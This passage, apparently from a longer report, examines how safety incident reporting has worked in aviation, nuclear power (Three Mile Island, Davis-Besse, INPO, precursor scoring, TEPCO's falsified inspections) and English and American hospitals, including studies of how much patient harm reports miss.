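The most urgent change came in March 2025, when the NTSB asked the FAA to close the dangerous part of Route 4 whenever jets were using runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction. The FAA went further and removed that stretch from the charts within days. The controllers' group had been asking for much the same thing for years.

The final report, adopted in January 2026, makes 50 new recommendations, of which 33 are to the FAA and eight to the Army. Several deal directly with the unused data. The Board wants the FAA to:

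- define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where such encounters happen;
- tell everyone involved about a near collision or collision-avoidance alert while the data are still available;
- share safety data with airlines and other outside users of the airspace, after an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

It recommends that the Army start monitoring flight data from its helicopters and find out why its pilots do not file reports. It also recommends that an independent panel examine the safety culture of the FAA's Air Traffic Organization.

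The public database is probably the most important of these recommendations for future reporting. Radar counts do not depend on whether a pilot noticed the other aircraft or chose to report it, and publishing them need not reveal who admitted a mistake. An airline, a union or a local newspaper could then ask the FAA why one airport had so many more close encounters than another. None of the recommendations would change the 2012 agreement that restricts the Board's access to the pooled data, although a good public database would make that access less important.

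Whether the FAA will comply is uncertain. In December 2025 it announced a single safety management system for the whole agency, which might bring scattered information together, but it declined an earlier recommendation from the Board. After two midair collisions in 2015, the Board asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers to use those accidents as examples in controllers' training. The companies agreed, but the FAA said that its existing instruction in "threat and error management" was enough and that all its controllers had completed it by the end of 2017. None of the Washington tower controllers whom investigators interviewed after the 2025 collision recognised the term.

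## Nuclear plant event reports before and after Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening to the reactor. The plant reported the event to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. The NRC and Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's designer, both investigated. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody had warned the operators there, and they made the same mistake, which badly damaged the core.

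In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core, and a tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure steady. A relief valve on the tank opens when the pressure gets too high and should close when it falls. If the valve sticks open, water escapes, the pressure keeps dropping, and some of the remaining water boils. The steam pushes water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge there shows a rising level while the reactor is running short of water.

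Operators had learned to worry about an overfull pressurizer. At both plants they saw the level rise and interfered with the emergency pumps, which had started automatically to replace the lost water. Davis-Besse avoided a serious accident because it was running at only 9% power and its crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. At Three Mile Island, on 28 March 1979, the leak went on for more than two hours, and the crew cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, published later that year, concludes that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the crew had left the pumps alone.

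### Where the warning stopped

The commission found that several people had seen the danger in time.

| When | Who had the information | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| September 1977 | Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, which both investigated Davis-Besse | Neither told other plants what operators should do |
| January 1978 | An NRC official, who saw that operators were likely to make this mistake | The NRC did not notify the utilities |
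| About February 1978 | A senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer, who wanted clearer instructions for operators | The warning "fell between the cracks" |
| April 1978 | An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, who sent Babcock & Wilcox an analysis of the misleading gauge | The designer took nine months to reply and never told its customers |

Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers. One had stuck at Three Mile Island a year earlier. The plant then installed a control room light that showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close. On the day of the accident, the light helped convince the crew that the valve was shut.

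Suppliers already had a legal duty to report defects. In late 1979 the NRC investigated whether the designer of the Three Mile Island reactor had violated it, under the title *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21*.

The reporting system captured the 1977 event. Someone noticed it, recognised it as reportable and filed a report, and the receiver investigated. But the information did not get from the people who had analysed the event to the people who would have to deal with the next one.

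A letter to every utility might still have failed. The Kemeny Commission found that the analysts who screened other plants' reports for Three Mile Island had no nuclear background and no instruction in how to screen them. Their summaries could take months to reach the right person, and the reviewer in the training department often did not get to them for several more months. Operators got one two-hour class a year on events at other plants. The plant's own reports to the NRC repeatedly omitted information. The company's programme for reporting and tracking equipment problems did not cover the relief valve because the company did not class it as "safety-related".

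Britain's National Operating Experience and Learning Group (2015) observes that many, if not all, investigations find that earlier experience elsewhere could have prevented the event. This is partly a selection effect, because when plant staff read a warning and fix a faulty valve, there is no accident and so no inquiry to record the success.

At least one operator later applied the lesson. On 26 February 1980 an electrical fault at Crystal River in Florida, also a Babcock & Wilcox plant, opened the relief valve and left about 70% of one set of instruments dead or inaccurate. The emergency pumps started. This time the operator decided he did not know enough to justify turning them off, and he let them run until the system overflowed and spilled about 43,000 gallons of reactor water into the containment building. The core was unharmed. By then, however, every reactor operator in America had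 heard of Three Mile Island from the television news rather than from an event report.

### Timed notifications and public reports

The NRC already required event reports before the Three Mile Island accident, and the number was rising every year. Reports from American plants rose from about 900 in 1973 to 4,900 in 1981, mainly because licences had become stricter about what to report and more reactors were running. After the accident, the agency replaced reporting requirements that varied from licence to licence with two national rules.

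The first rule, 10 CFR 50.72, requires plants to notify the NRC through a dedicated emergency system. Plants must report a declared emergency within an hour and most lesser events within four or eight hours, so that the agency can help while the event is still under way. The second rule, 10 CFR 50.73, requires a public written report, called a licensee event report, that describes the event and its causes. In the early 1980s most written reports were due within 30 days. *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) revised both rules, and the current text, in eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, allows 60 days from the discovery of the event.

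American plants filed 165 of these reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). That is about 97% fewer than in 1981, but the reporting threshold has also changed, so the decline does not show that reactors are 30 times safer. Plants do not usually file a report now when one of two redundant pumps fails. In 1982 such failures were common enough that the industry's screening form had a box for them. The NRC has since proposed dropping some telephone notifications for non-emergency events.

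Fewer reports can be an improvement if analysts then have time to read the important ones. Today NRC staff sort incoming information by its potential importance for safety. They email minor items to colleagues who have asked for them. A manager may take charge of a serious item, gather more facts and recommend a warning to other plants or a change in regulation, a step that nobody completed in 1977.

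The NRC still occasionally identifies events late. It also regulates hospitals that use radioactive material, and it did not identify a fiscal 2023 event at a Kansas City hospital as one that might belong in its annual report to Congress until July 2025. The agency attributed the delay to an oversight by its staff.

### The industry's own network

The utilities had their own reasons to act, since an accident at one company's reactor could turn the public against everyone else's. Within a year of Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body in Atlanta that studies events and evaluates plants. INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) Program Description* (1982) explains how the institute planned to prevent a similar accident.

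1. Plants mailed their event reports to INPO at the same time as to the NRC, and posted urgent news on a shared computer network.
2. An experienced engineer screened each report. If he judged it unimportant, a second engineer had to agree before INPO closed the file.
3. INPO sent early notice of significant events to all the utilities, then worked out what plants should do about them. It expected 3–4% of events to get this far, which at the time meant 150 to 200 a year.
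4. It issued recommendations in red, yellow or green, according to urgency.
5. When its teams later evaluated a plant, they checked what the plant had done about them.

The criteria for a significant event included whether it could have been more dangerous under different plant conditions and whether operators had fundamentally misunderstood how the plant behaves. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse met both, because it happened at 9% power and its operators relied on the wrong gauge.

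The final step most distinguishes INPO from the systems in other industries. NASA's alerts, for example, have no such follow-up. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded after Chernobyl, works in a similar way across borders. According to WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*, members are expected to carry out the recommendations, and visiting teams from other plants evaluate how well they have done so. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes how reactor designers and other suppliers can also take part in INPO. This gives a company in Babcock & Wilcox's position a regular channel to its customers.

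After the accident, the NRC also required every plant to have a procedure for getting outside experience to its operators and into their training. Plants had to keep unimportant material from reaching operators, since it could obscure the important material. Utilities could use INPO's screening to help meet the requirement, but INPO warned them not to substitute its visits for their own audits.

### Public reports and private lessons

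INPO does not publish its reports. In a reply to a freedom-of-information request, the NRC (2019) passed on INPO's view that they are confidential commercial information. One of the documents, about a loss of electrical power, was numbered 56-81 and apparently dates from 1981, so INPO was still claiming confidentiality for it almost 40 years later.

There is a reasonable case for confidentiality. A company, like a nurse or a pilot, is less candid when others may use its account against it. Confidentiality also lets INPO compare plants bluntly, because a manager may accept harsh criticism from engineers at other utilities if it stays private.

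INPO's approach is close to the reverse of aviation's confidential model, which withholds names but publishes accounts of events. Other utilities in INPO's network can know which plant had an event, but the public cannot read the analysis, so outsiders cannot judge whether INPO noticed a dangerous plant or how hard it pressed for improvements. INPO also has a semi-public role. The NRC lets utilities rely on its screening, and the two bodies jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) under the international Convention on Nuclear Safety.

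Mandatory public reports and a confidential industry exchange work better together than either would alone. INPO's early screening relied mainly on the reports that plants were legally required to send the NRC, and its engineers then telephoned the plants for whatever the reports had left out. If the utilities had offered a confidential exchange in place of public reports, nobody outside the industry could have checked the basic facts. What happened in 1977 is also a reason to send reports to more than one organization, because the regulator and the designer each had the information and failed to pass it on.

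### Scoring how close an event came

In a simple count of event reports, a stuck valve at low power and a jammed door carry the same weight. The Accident Sequence Precursor programme tries to correct for this by estimating the probability that each event would have led to core damage. An expert review group recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, and the NRC began it in the summer of 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

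The analyst takes what actually failed as given, and asks what else would have had to fail. Suppose a reactor shuts down and its main safety system does not work. A backup fails 1 time in 10. If that fails too, the operators can still restore cooling by hand, and they fail 1 time in 50. The main system has already failed, so its probability is 1:

1 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 1/500, or 2 in 1,000

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one still holds after the earlier failures have happened. If the same botched maintenance disabled both the main system and the backup, the backup's chance of failure goes from 1 in 10 to near certainty, and the score rises to 1 in 50. Much of the analyst's skill goes into spotting such links between failures.

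Sometimes a test shows that a pump has been broken for three months, although nothing happened that required it. The analyst then has to include the chance that the plant would have needed the pump during that time. If an event that requires the pump occurs about once in ten years, the chance of one in those three months is about 1 in 40. If 1 in 500 such events would damage the core with the pump broken, the probability of core damage over the three months is 1 in 20,000. The analyst then subtracts the much smaller probability of core damage over the same period with a working pump.

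The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives the thresholds.

| Probability of core damage | Label |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

The shutdown in the example is therefore a significant precursor, and the broken pump is an ordinary one. For actual shutdowns and similar upsets, the minimum threshold can be higher than one in a million, depending on the plant. A transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana in March 2024 scored 6 in a million, but did not count as a precursor because that plant's threshold was 18 in a million.

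The 1977 event at Davis-Besse scored 1 in 1,000, just enough to count as significant. One accident is not enough to tell whether that probability was too low, even though the event closely resembled a real meltdown. Adding up the scores is more informative, because the sum estimates how many meltdowns to expect from all the close calls. The NRC's significant precursors from 1973 to 1979, excluding the accident itself, add up to about 0.96, and there was one meltdown. Most of that total comes from a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, which scored 4 in 10, and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California in 1978, which scored 3 in 10.

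The same sum for 1980 to 2002 is about 0.06, and there were no significant precursors from 2003 to the end of 2024. The NRC has changed its models and screening criteria over time, so the exact size of the drop means little. Still, a fall this large is good evidence that American reactors became safer after Three Mile Island. It is harder to say how much of the fall is due to event reporting, because the NRC also demanded better training, control rooms and equipment.

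The reports did not prevent every repeat. In June 1985, six years after Three Mile Island, Davis-Besse lost its normal supply of cooling water, an operator's error cut off the emergency supply, and the relief valve failed to close properly. The same kind of valve had failed at Three Mile Island and in Davis-Besse's 1977 event. The 1985 event scored 1 in 100, ten times worse than the one in 1977.

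### What the scores leave out

An initial screening removed 141 of the 165 event reports in 2024, and analysts ended up with ten precursors. They learned of one, a failed diesel generator, from an inspection, because the plant had not filed an event report. The programme therefore has some protection against unreported events, but not much. Analysts usually look back no more than a year for other faults that might have overlapped with the one they are studying. Most of the computer models still leave out fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge these separately. The programme also excludes security events.

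The NRC counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period, with no significant trend within the decade. It takes the lack of an increase as a sign that its oversight and the companies' own efforts are effective. This is plausible, but two of the 74 events made up about 65% of the total risk. When so few events account for most of the risk, the total could change a lot while the count stays steady.

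How reliable emergency diesel generators, which power a plant when the grid fails, appear to be depends on which problems are counted. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Operating Experience* (2025) examined 94 inspection findings about them, all in the least serious category, and found no continuous upward trend. The precursor analysts, who count the more dangerous failures, found 16 involving diesel generators in the three years to 2024, equal to the highest three-year total on record. The minor findings alone would not have shown this, though the ten-year trend in the diesel precursors is not statistically significant.

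Turning the scores into a target is also risky. By the late 1990s the NRC (1999) was using the programme to monitor its own performance, with a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year. Such a goal gives an agency a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible estimates. The commissioners seem to have recognised the problem, because when they moved the programme to the research office in 1998 they insisted that it stay independent of licensing.

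### International reports and the INES scale

Countries share event reports through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs with the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly rich countries. National authorities choose which events to submit, and access is largely restricted to regulators and the industry. An operator can learn about a stuck valve in another country through the system only if that country's authorities know about it and think it worth reporting.

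The public is more likely to encounter the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). It runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, with 0 for events of no safety significance. Each step is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island is rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7. The scale gives officials and journalists a common way to describe severity, as intended. It does not cover causes, and it is poorly suited to comparing countries because each one rates its own events. First ratings can also be badly wrong. Japan rated the Fukushima accident 4 on its second day, then raised it to 5 and, a month after the tsunami, to 7.

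### The hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse

By the start of this century, the nuclear industry could describe its safety record as a success. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, published by the industry's lobby group, NEI, credits INPO and the NRC's focus on risk for what it calls the highest levels of safety and reliability in the world. The fall in precursor scores supports part of this claim.

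In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor. Coolant had leaked through cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid, and its boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, kept the coolant in. Together with two other faults found around the same time, the condition scored 6 in 1,000. It was the seventh time Davis-Besse had appeared on the list of significant precursors.

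The NRC and the industry already knew that nozzles could crack and that boric acid corrodes steel. In 2001, after dangerous cracks were found at another plant, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors about their nozzles and wanted those at the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner persuaded the agency to let the plant run until February. NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, quotes a document from the time in which the NRC accepted that the risk might exceed its normal guidelines but concluded that it would not be "undue". NIRS argues that the agency could not rule out a forbidden level of risk and ignored it, a criticism that the hole in the lid makes hard to dismiss.

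Event reporting could not have caught this by itself. The 60-day deadline for a written report starts at discovery, so a plant that does not look under the crust of dried boric acid on its reactor has nothing to report. Precursor scoring has the same gap, because no analyst could score the hole until someone had found it. The reports the plant did send were also unreliable. In 2006 the Justice Department announced that the operating company would pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and the company accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about past inspections.

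An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience, much as the Kemeny Commission had found 23 years earlier. In 2005 the NRC set up its current programme for learning from events. In 2025 the NRC's Office of the Inspector General found that the programme was helping inspectors check diesel generators effectively, but that its written guidance was out of date, staff were relying on informal instruction sheets, and nobody had formally evaluated the programme since 2012.

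### Falsified inspections at TEPCO

People at Davis-Besse avoided looking closely, whereas inspectors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Japan's largest utility, found cracks and the company changed the records. In August 2002 the Japanese government and TEPCO disclosed 29 suspected cases of falsified inspection or repair records, some from the 1980s. The cases included suspected falsification of records about cracks in the shrouds, the large steel cylinders that surround reactor cores.

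The case began with Kei Sugaoka, a Japanese-American inspector who had worked for General Electric at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2000 he told the Japanese authorities about a cracked steam dryer (a part that removes water droplets from steam) that he believed TEPCO was hiding. Despite a new law meant to protect whistleblowers, the regulator gave his name to TEPCO, effectively shutting him out of the industry, according to a 2011 investigation by The New York Times. The regulator then told TEPCO to inspect its own reactors and allowed it to keep running them for two more years.

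Anyone else at a Japanese plant with something to report could draw the obvious conclusion.

The rules had also discouraged honest reporting. Japan had no clear standard for how much cracking was safe in a reactor in service, so in effect parts had to be as good as new. An engineer who thought a crack harmless could expect a long shutdown if he reported it and was unlikely to be caught if he did not, because the regulator relied heavily on the company's own records. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts silence under these conditions. Japan later adopted a standard that lets a plant keep running with a crack if engineers can show that it is safe. That gives plants less reason to hide cracks, though it also meant that some of what TEPCO had hidden would from then on be legal.

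TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection. It did not reveal until 2007 that control rods had slipped out of a shut-down reactor at Fukushima Daiichi in 1978 and started a chain reaction that lasted for hours. Rods slipped and started a chain reaction in much the same way in 1999 at Shika, a plant owned by another Japanese utility, which also kept its accident secret until 2007.

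## Hospital incident reports and the harm they miss

Hospitals took the idea of incident reporting from aviation and applied it on a far larger scale. Staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) file about as many reports every half hour as American nuclear plants filed in all of 2024 (165). Hospitals also offer an unusually good test of incident reporting, because researchers can check the reports against patients' notes, which often show harm that nobody reported. Researchers who have done this found that the reports miss most of the harm.

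### England's national database

England began collecting incident reports nationally in 2003, through the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS). By March 2009 the system had received 3.29 million reports, according to the National Patient Safety Agency's *Quarterly Data Summary* (2009), although 22 NHS organisations had sent none in the latest quarter. A new service, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), opened in July 2021 and had fully replaced the NRLS by July 2024.

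Usually a nurse or doctor fills in a form on the hospital's own software, which passes the details to the national database. Patients and the public can also record events directly. NHS contracts require hospitals, pharmacies and GP practices (family doctors) to connect to the service, but staff mostly decide for themselves what to record. The main exceptions are some deaths and cases of severe harm, for which other rules require notification.

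The service received 829,300 records in the first three months of 2026, according to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026). At that rate it collects more records in nine months than NASA's aviation system has collected in 50 years. About 97% of the records described incidents, which under the NHS definition include near misses. All 205 NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and mental health services, took part, and they recorded 94% of the incidents. Only 573 of England's 6,235 GP practices recorded anything, for a total of 1,554 incidents. A family doctor's prescribing mistake is therefore much less likely to reach the database than a fall on a ward.

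Whoever records an incident also grades the physical harm. In early 2026, staff graded 64% of incidents as causing no harm, 30% as causing low harm, and about 1% as severe or fatal. The change of system showed how unreliable these grades can be.

| Physical harm | NRLS monthly average, January 2021 to September 2023 | LFPSE monthly average, July to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3% |
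| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +30% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +87% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128% |

Recorded deaths more than doubled, but in its *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026), NHS England considers it unlikely that actual harm rose this much. Trusts used to upload reports by hand and could correct the grades first, whereas the new service receives each report as soon as someone files it. Many users were also new to the system. The figures for early 2026 are also odd, because fatal incidents (4,126) outnumbered severe ones (3,611). Some staff may be choosing "fatal" whenever the patient later died, whether or not the incident was the cause.

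National reviewers use the grades to decide which reports to read first. The service receives reports of about 8,900 incidents a day, too many for clinicians to study individually, but only about 86 are severe or fatal. The reviewers look for dangers that hospitals may not have recognised or cannot fix alone, and search the database for similar events. If a problem is serious enough, NHS England issues a national alert, telling hospitals what to do and by when.

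The NHS grades incidents by the harm that resulted, which is a poor guide to how close they came to killing someone. If a pharmacist catches a tenfold overdose just before a nurse gives it, the correct grade is "no harm", and the report is grouped with more than 470,000 others from the same quarter. American nuclear analysts would ask what else had to go wrong for the patient to die, and they might find that nothing else did.

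### Searching patients' notes for unreported harm

To measure the capture rate, researchers need to find harm without relying on reports. Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents*, used the notes from 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital in early 2004. Nurses screened the notes for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and doctors then judged whether an incident had occurred. The researchers compared the results with the hospital's incident reports for the same patients.

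The two methods together found 324 incidents, of which staff had reported 54, or 17%. The reporting system did worse when patients were harmed, picking up six of 110 such admissions. The hospital sent more reports to the national database than most, so its system was not unusually weak. Reports did add 21 incidents that the notes had missed, but all were minor.

Incident reporting performed even worse in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011), which studied three leading American hospitals chosen partly for their strong safety programmes. Reviewers searched 795 patients' records from October 2004 for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote, and investigated each one. Together with the study's other methods, this found 393 harmful events, while the hospitals' voluntary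 reporting systems had caught four.

In two national studies, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) looked for harm in the records of a sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had caught it. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) put the capture rate at 14%. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* followed in July 2025. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 events in the later study. They had missed 49% of the events, and it was unclear whether they had caught another 16%.

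| Study | Patients | Share of harm that hospitals' systems captured |
|---|---|---|
| Sari and colleagues | 1,006 admissions, one English hospital, 2004 | 5% of admissions with harm |
| Classen and colleagues | 795 patients, three American hospitals, 2004 | 1% of events |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | National Medicare sample, 2008 | 14% of events |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | 770 Medicare patients, 2018 | About 35% of events, with 16% unclear |

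In the last two rows, the 2012 figure covers only incident reporting systems, while the 2025 figure also counts events that hospitals found through other kinds of surveillance. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* described the newer result as an improvement, but some or all of the rise could come from counting these other kinds of surveillance.

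Classen and colleagues counted any injury from medical care, preventable or not. If a patient bleeds after taking the right drug at the right dose, a nurse may consider it a known complication and not file a report. The 1% figure therefore does not mean that staff concealed, or even noticed, 99 out of every 100 mistakes.

Definitions also explain much of the gap in the HHS inspector general's studies. In the 2012 study, 61% of harmful events were of a kind that staff did not think they had to report, and another 25% were of a kind that they usually reported but had not reported this time. In terms of the formula for report counts, staff recognised 39% of the events as reportable and reported about a third of those. Removing every fear of punishment and making the form effortless could at best have raised the capture rate from 14% to 39%. To go further, hospitals would have had to change what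 their staff regarded as an incident. The 2025 study also found that many hospitals applied narrow definitions of harm.

Hospitals in the 2025 study were no more likely to capture severe events than milder ones, Fierce Healthcare reports. Hospitals also failed to report some events that they knew about and were legally required to report. Of 94 events that hospitals had captured, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to an outside body, and they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, though these numbers are small.

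HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies agree on a common list of harms and that hospital inspectors prioritize the rule requiring hospitals to track and prevent harm. The agencies accepted the first recommendation but had not carried it out at the last update. The agency responsible for the inspectors neither accepted nor rejected the second, and HHS OIG closed it in November 2025 although nothing had been done.

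Searching patients' notes also gives a rate of harm that researchers can follow over time. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that about a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2018, compared with 27% in October 2008. With 770 patients in the later sample, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance. After a decade of incident reporting and other safety work in hospitals, the measured rate had changed little.

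Record reviews are too expensive to run on every patient, and they find only what someone wrote down. The notes may record that a patient received the wrong drug but not that two boxes looked alike. A hospital could estimate how much harm it causes by reviewing a random sample of notes each year, as Sari and colleagues suggest, and use its incident reports to find out how particular mistakes happen.

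### Whether a high reporting rate is a good sign

In early 2026, recorded incidents at England's acute trusts, which run general hospitals, ranged from 9 to 124 per 1,000 bed days (a bed day is one patient occupying a bed overnight). NHS England warns readers not to assume that a trust with a low rate is safe or one with a high rate is dangerous. Its *Data principles* add that presenting the figures misleadingly could discourage staff from recording events. NHS England nevertheless began publishing a rate for each trust in 2025, and some people probably use the figures to rank trusts.

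Some evidence suggests that low reporting is a bad sign. England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), compared its ratings of trusts with the 2016 NHS staff survey. HSJ, a British health service journal, reported that 34% of staff at trusts rated inadequate had seen a potentially harmful error, near miss or incident in the previous month. That share was higher than at other trusts, but these staff were less likely to report what they saw. A manager at such a trust could cite a low count of reports as evidence of safe care.

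*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) covers every acute hospital in England during the NRLS's early period. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better scores for safety culture in the staff survey and better risk-management ratings from the body that handles legal claims against the NHS. A smaller share of their reports concerned slips and falls, which suggests their staff were also reporting less obvious problems. These findings are the main evidence for the common view that more reports are a good sign.

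Part of that link may be circular, because the survey measures included questions about incident reporting. Staff who say their hospital encourages reporting would be expected to report more, regardless of what happens to patients. Hutchinson and colleagues also found no apparent association between hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates, adjusted for the kinds of patients each hospital treated.

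Six years later, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) examined whether reporting rates could identify safer hospitals now that staff were filing over a million reports a year. In data for 2011, a trust's overall reporting rate had no significant relationship with its adjusted death rate (a correlation of −0.01), its patients' satisfaction or its staffing. The paper concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety.

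The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Howell and colleagues also found that trusts had higher reporting rates where staff said that management encouraged reporting, and lower rates where staff said that it punished those involved. But the strongest of these correlations was only 0.26, which explains about 7% of the variation between trusts. In *Exploring the impact of safety culture on incident reporting*, Kaya, Ustebay and Nixon (2023) later used machine learning to try to predict reporting from the staff survey, but did not achieve high accuracy. Culture appears to influence reporting, but too weakly to infer one from the other.

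Howell and colleagues' regression does not support the statement in their abstract that trusts with more reports faced fewer legal claims. It shows no significant link between claims and the overall reporting rate, and trusts with more reports of harm faced more claims.

One would expect no link between reporting rates and death rates if good hospitals both prevent more incidents and report more of those that remain. Suppose one hospital has 1,000 incidents and its staff report 30% of them, while a worse one has 2,000 and its staff report 15%. Both file 300 reports. Death rates are also a crude measure of safety, since most patients who die in hospital die of their illness. So the studies rule out the reporting rate as a simple measure of safety, but they do not prove that reporting is useless.

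A very low reporting rate is still a good reason for a regulator to visit and ask questions, provided that someone has checked the calculation. In April 2026 NHS England corrected its figures for ambulance trusts because it had left two months of activity out of the denominator, which made their reporting rates look much too high.

### Copying aviation's collection of reports

Carl Macrae, a British safety researcher, and Kaveh Shojania, a Canadian physician, think the argument about rates misses the purpose of reporting. Macrae thinks an incident report should start an inquiry. Aviation had investigated serious events for decades before it began collecting large numbers of reports, and it had people whose job was to find the causes of reported problems and get them fixed. Healthcare built databases without such investigators, then measured its success by the number of reports, even when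 many of them described the same kind of event.

Shojania, who speaks from inside a hospital, makes a similar complaint in AHRQ PSNet's *Conversation with Kaveh G. Shojania, MD*, an interview on the US government's patient safety website. He says that hospitals wasted years on web-based forms and "fancy pie charts" of data that were useless in aggregate. A report of an event that deserves investigation can take weeks or months to reach the right person, and by then the people involved have forgotten the details. He has also described a junior doctor whose team reported a series of problems on one ward, saw no response and stopped reporting them, so on a chart the ward would appear to have become safer.

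Surveys suggest this experience is common. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a 2025 review of research on the NHS, describes a survey of healthcare staff in which only 28% of those who had filed a report received feedback on the outcome. Sixty percent had seen similar incidents happen again. In the 2025 NHS staff survey, about 55% of staff were confident that their organisation would address concerns about unsafe care, according to Patient Safety Learning, a British charity.

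Hospitals also need more from their reports than airlines do. Healthcare IT News' *Another Look* points out that aviation does not need a reporting system for crashes, because everyone sees them on the news. Its confidential system can concentrate on near misses. In a hospital the harm may be invisible, since patients are already ill and a death from a drug error can look like a death from disease. The NHS therefore uses one database to count harm, collect near misses and find rare hazards, but counting harm produces so many reports that they hinder the other two tasks.

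The critics are right about hospitals but give aviation a little too much credit. Before the 2025 collision at Washington, the FAA had the reports and a proposed solution, yet it left the helicopter route where it was. Professional investigators helped only after the crash. Macrae and Stewart themselves warn in *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?* that oversimplified success stories from aviation tend to irritate clinicians.

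Some researchers think there is more to learn from the existing databases than the critics allow. One group had analysed more than 50,000 written accounts from general practice and other primary care. In *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, the group agreed that simply seeking more reports was a mistake, but saw an opportunity in targeting particular professions or problems. This seems reasonable, because a researcher who reads 500 accounts of one kind of mistake may find a cause that none of the reporters could see, even though counting the accounts would reveal very little.

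### Investigating fewer events in more depth

The NHS used to expect trusts to investigate every event that met its definition of a serious incident, and to finish within a fixed time. Most trusts used root cause analysis, a structured method of tracing an event to its underlying causes. In one survey in the 2025 review, 27 of 29 mental health trusts named it as their main method.

The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which NHS England published in 2022, moved away from this approach. Each trust now studies its reports, complaints and other records, and writes a plan for which kinds of event it will investigate in depth. For others it can choose a quicker response, such as a discussion among the staff who were there. Some events still require a full investigation, including deaths probably due to problems in care.

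Suppose that 50 patients a year break a hip in falls at one hospital trust. Its investigators could write 50 reports, many of them recommending more staff training. Or they could study five of the falls closely, compare the wards with others where patients rarely fall, and spend the remaining time changing the wards. The second plan will probably teach them more, but 45 families may not get the full investigation they want.

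A trust that chooses its own priorities can leave out the department whose problems would embarrass it most. INPO, the American nuclear industry's institute, was also selective, but its engineers did not work for the plant concerned and its visiting teams followed up. Such a trust needs a similar outside check.

Choosing promising events to investigate is also not enough by itself. In the 2012 study, HHS OIG found that American hospitals investigated the reports that seemed most likely to lead to improvements, but then made few changes. NHS England suggests that staff may now give less priority to recording events that caused little or no harm, possibly because of the new English framework. If so, some near misses are going unrecorded, and severe incidents will make up a larger share of the database even if care stays the same.

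### Reports that changed what hospitals do

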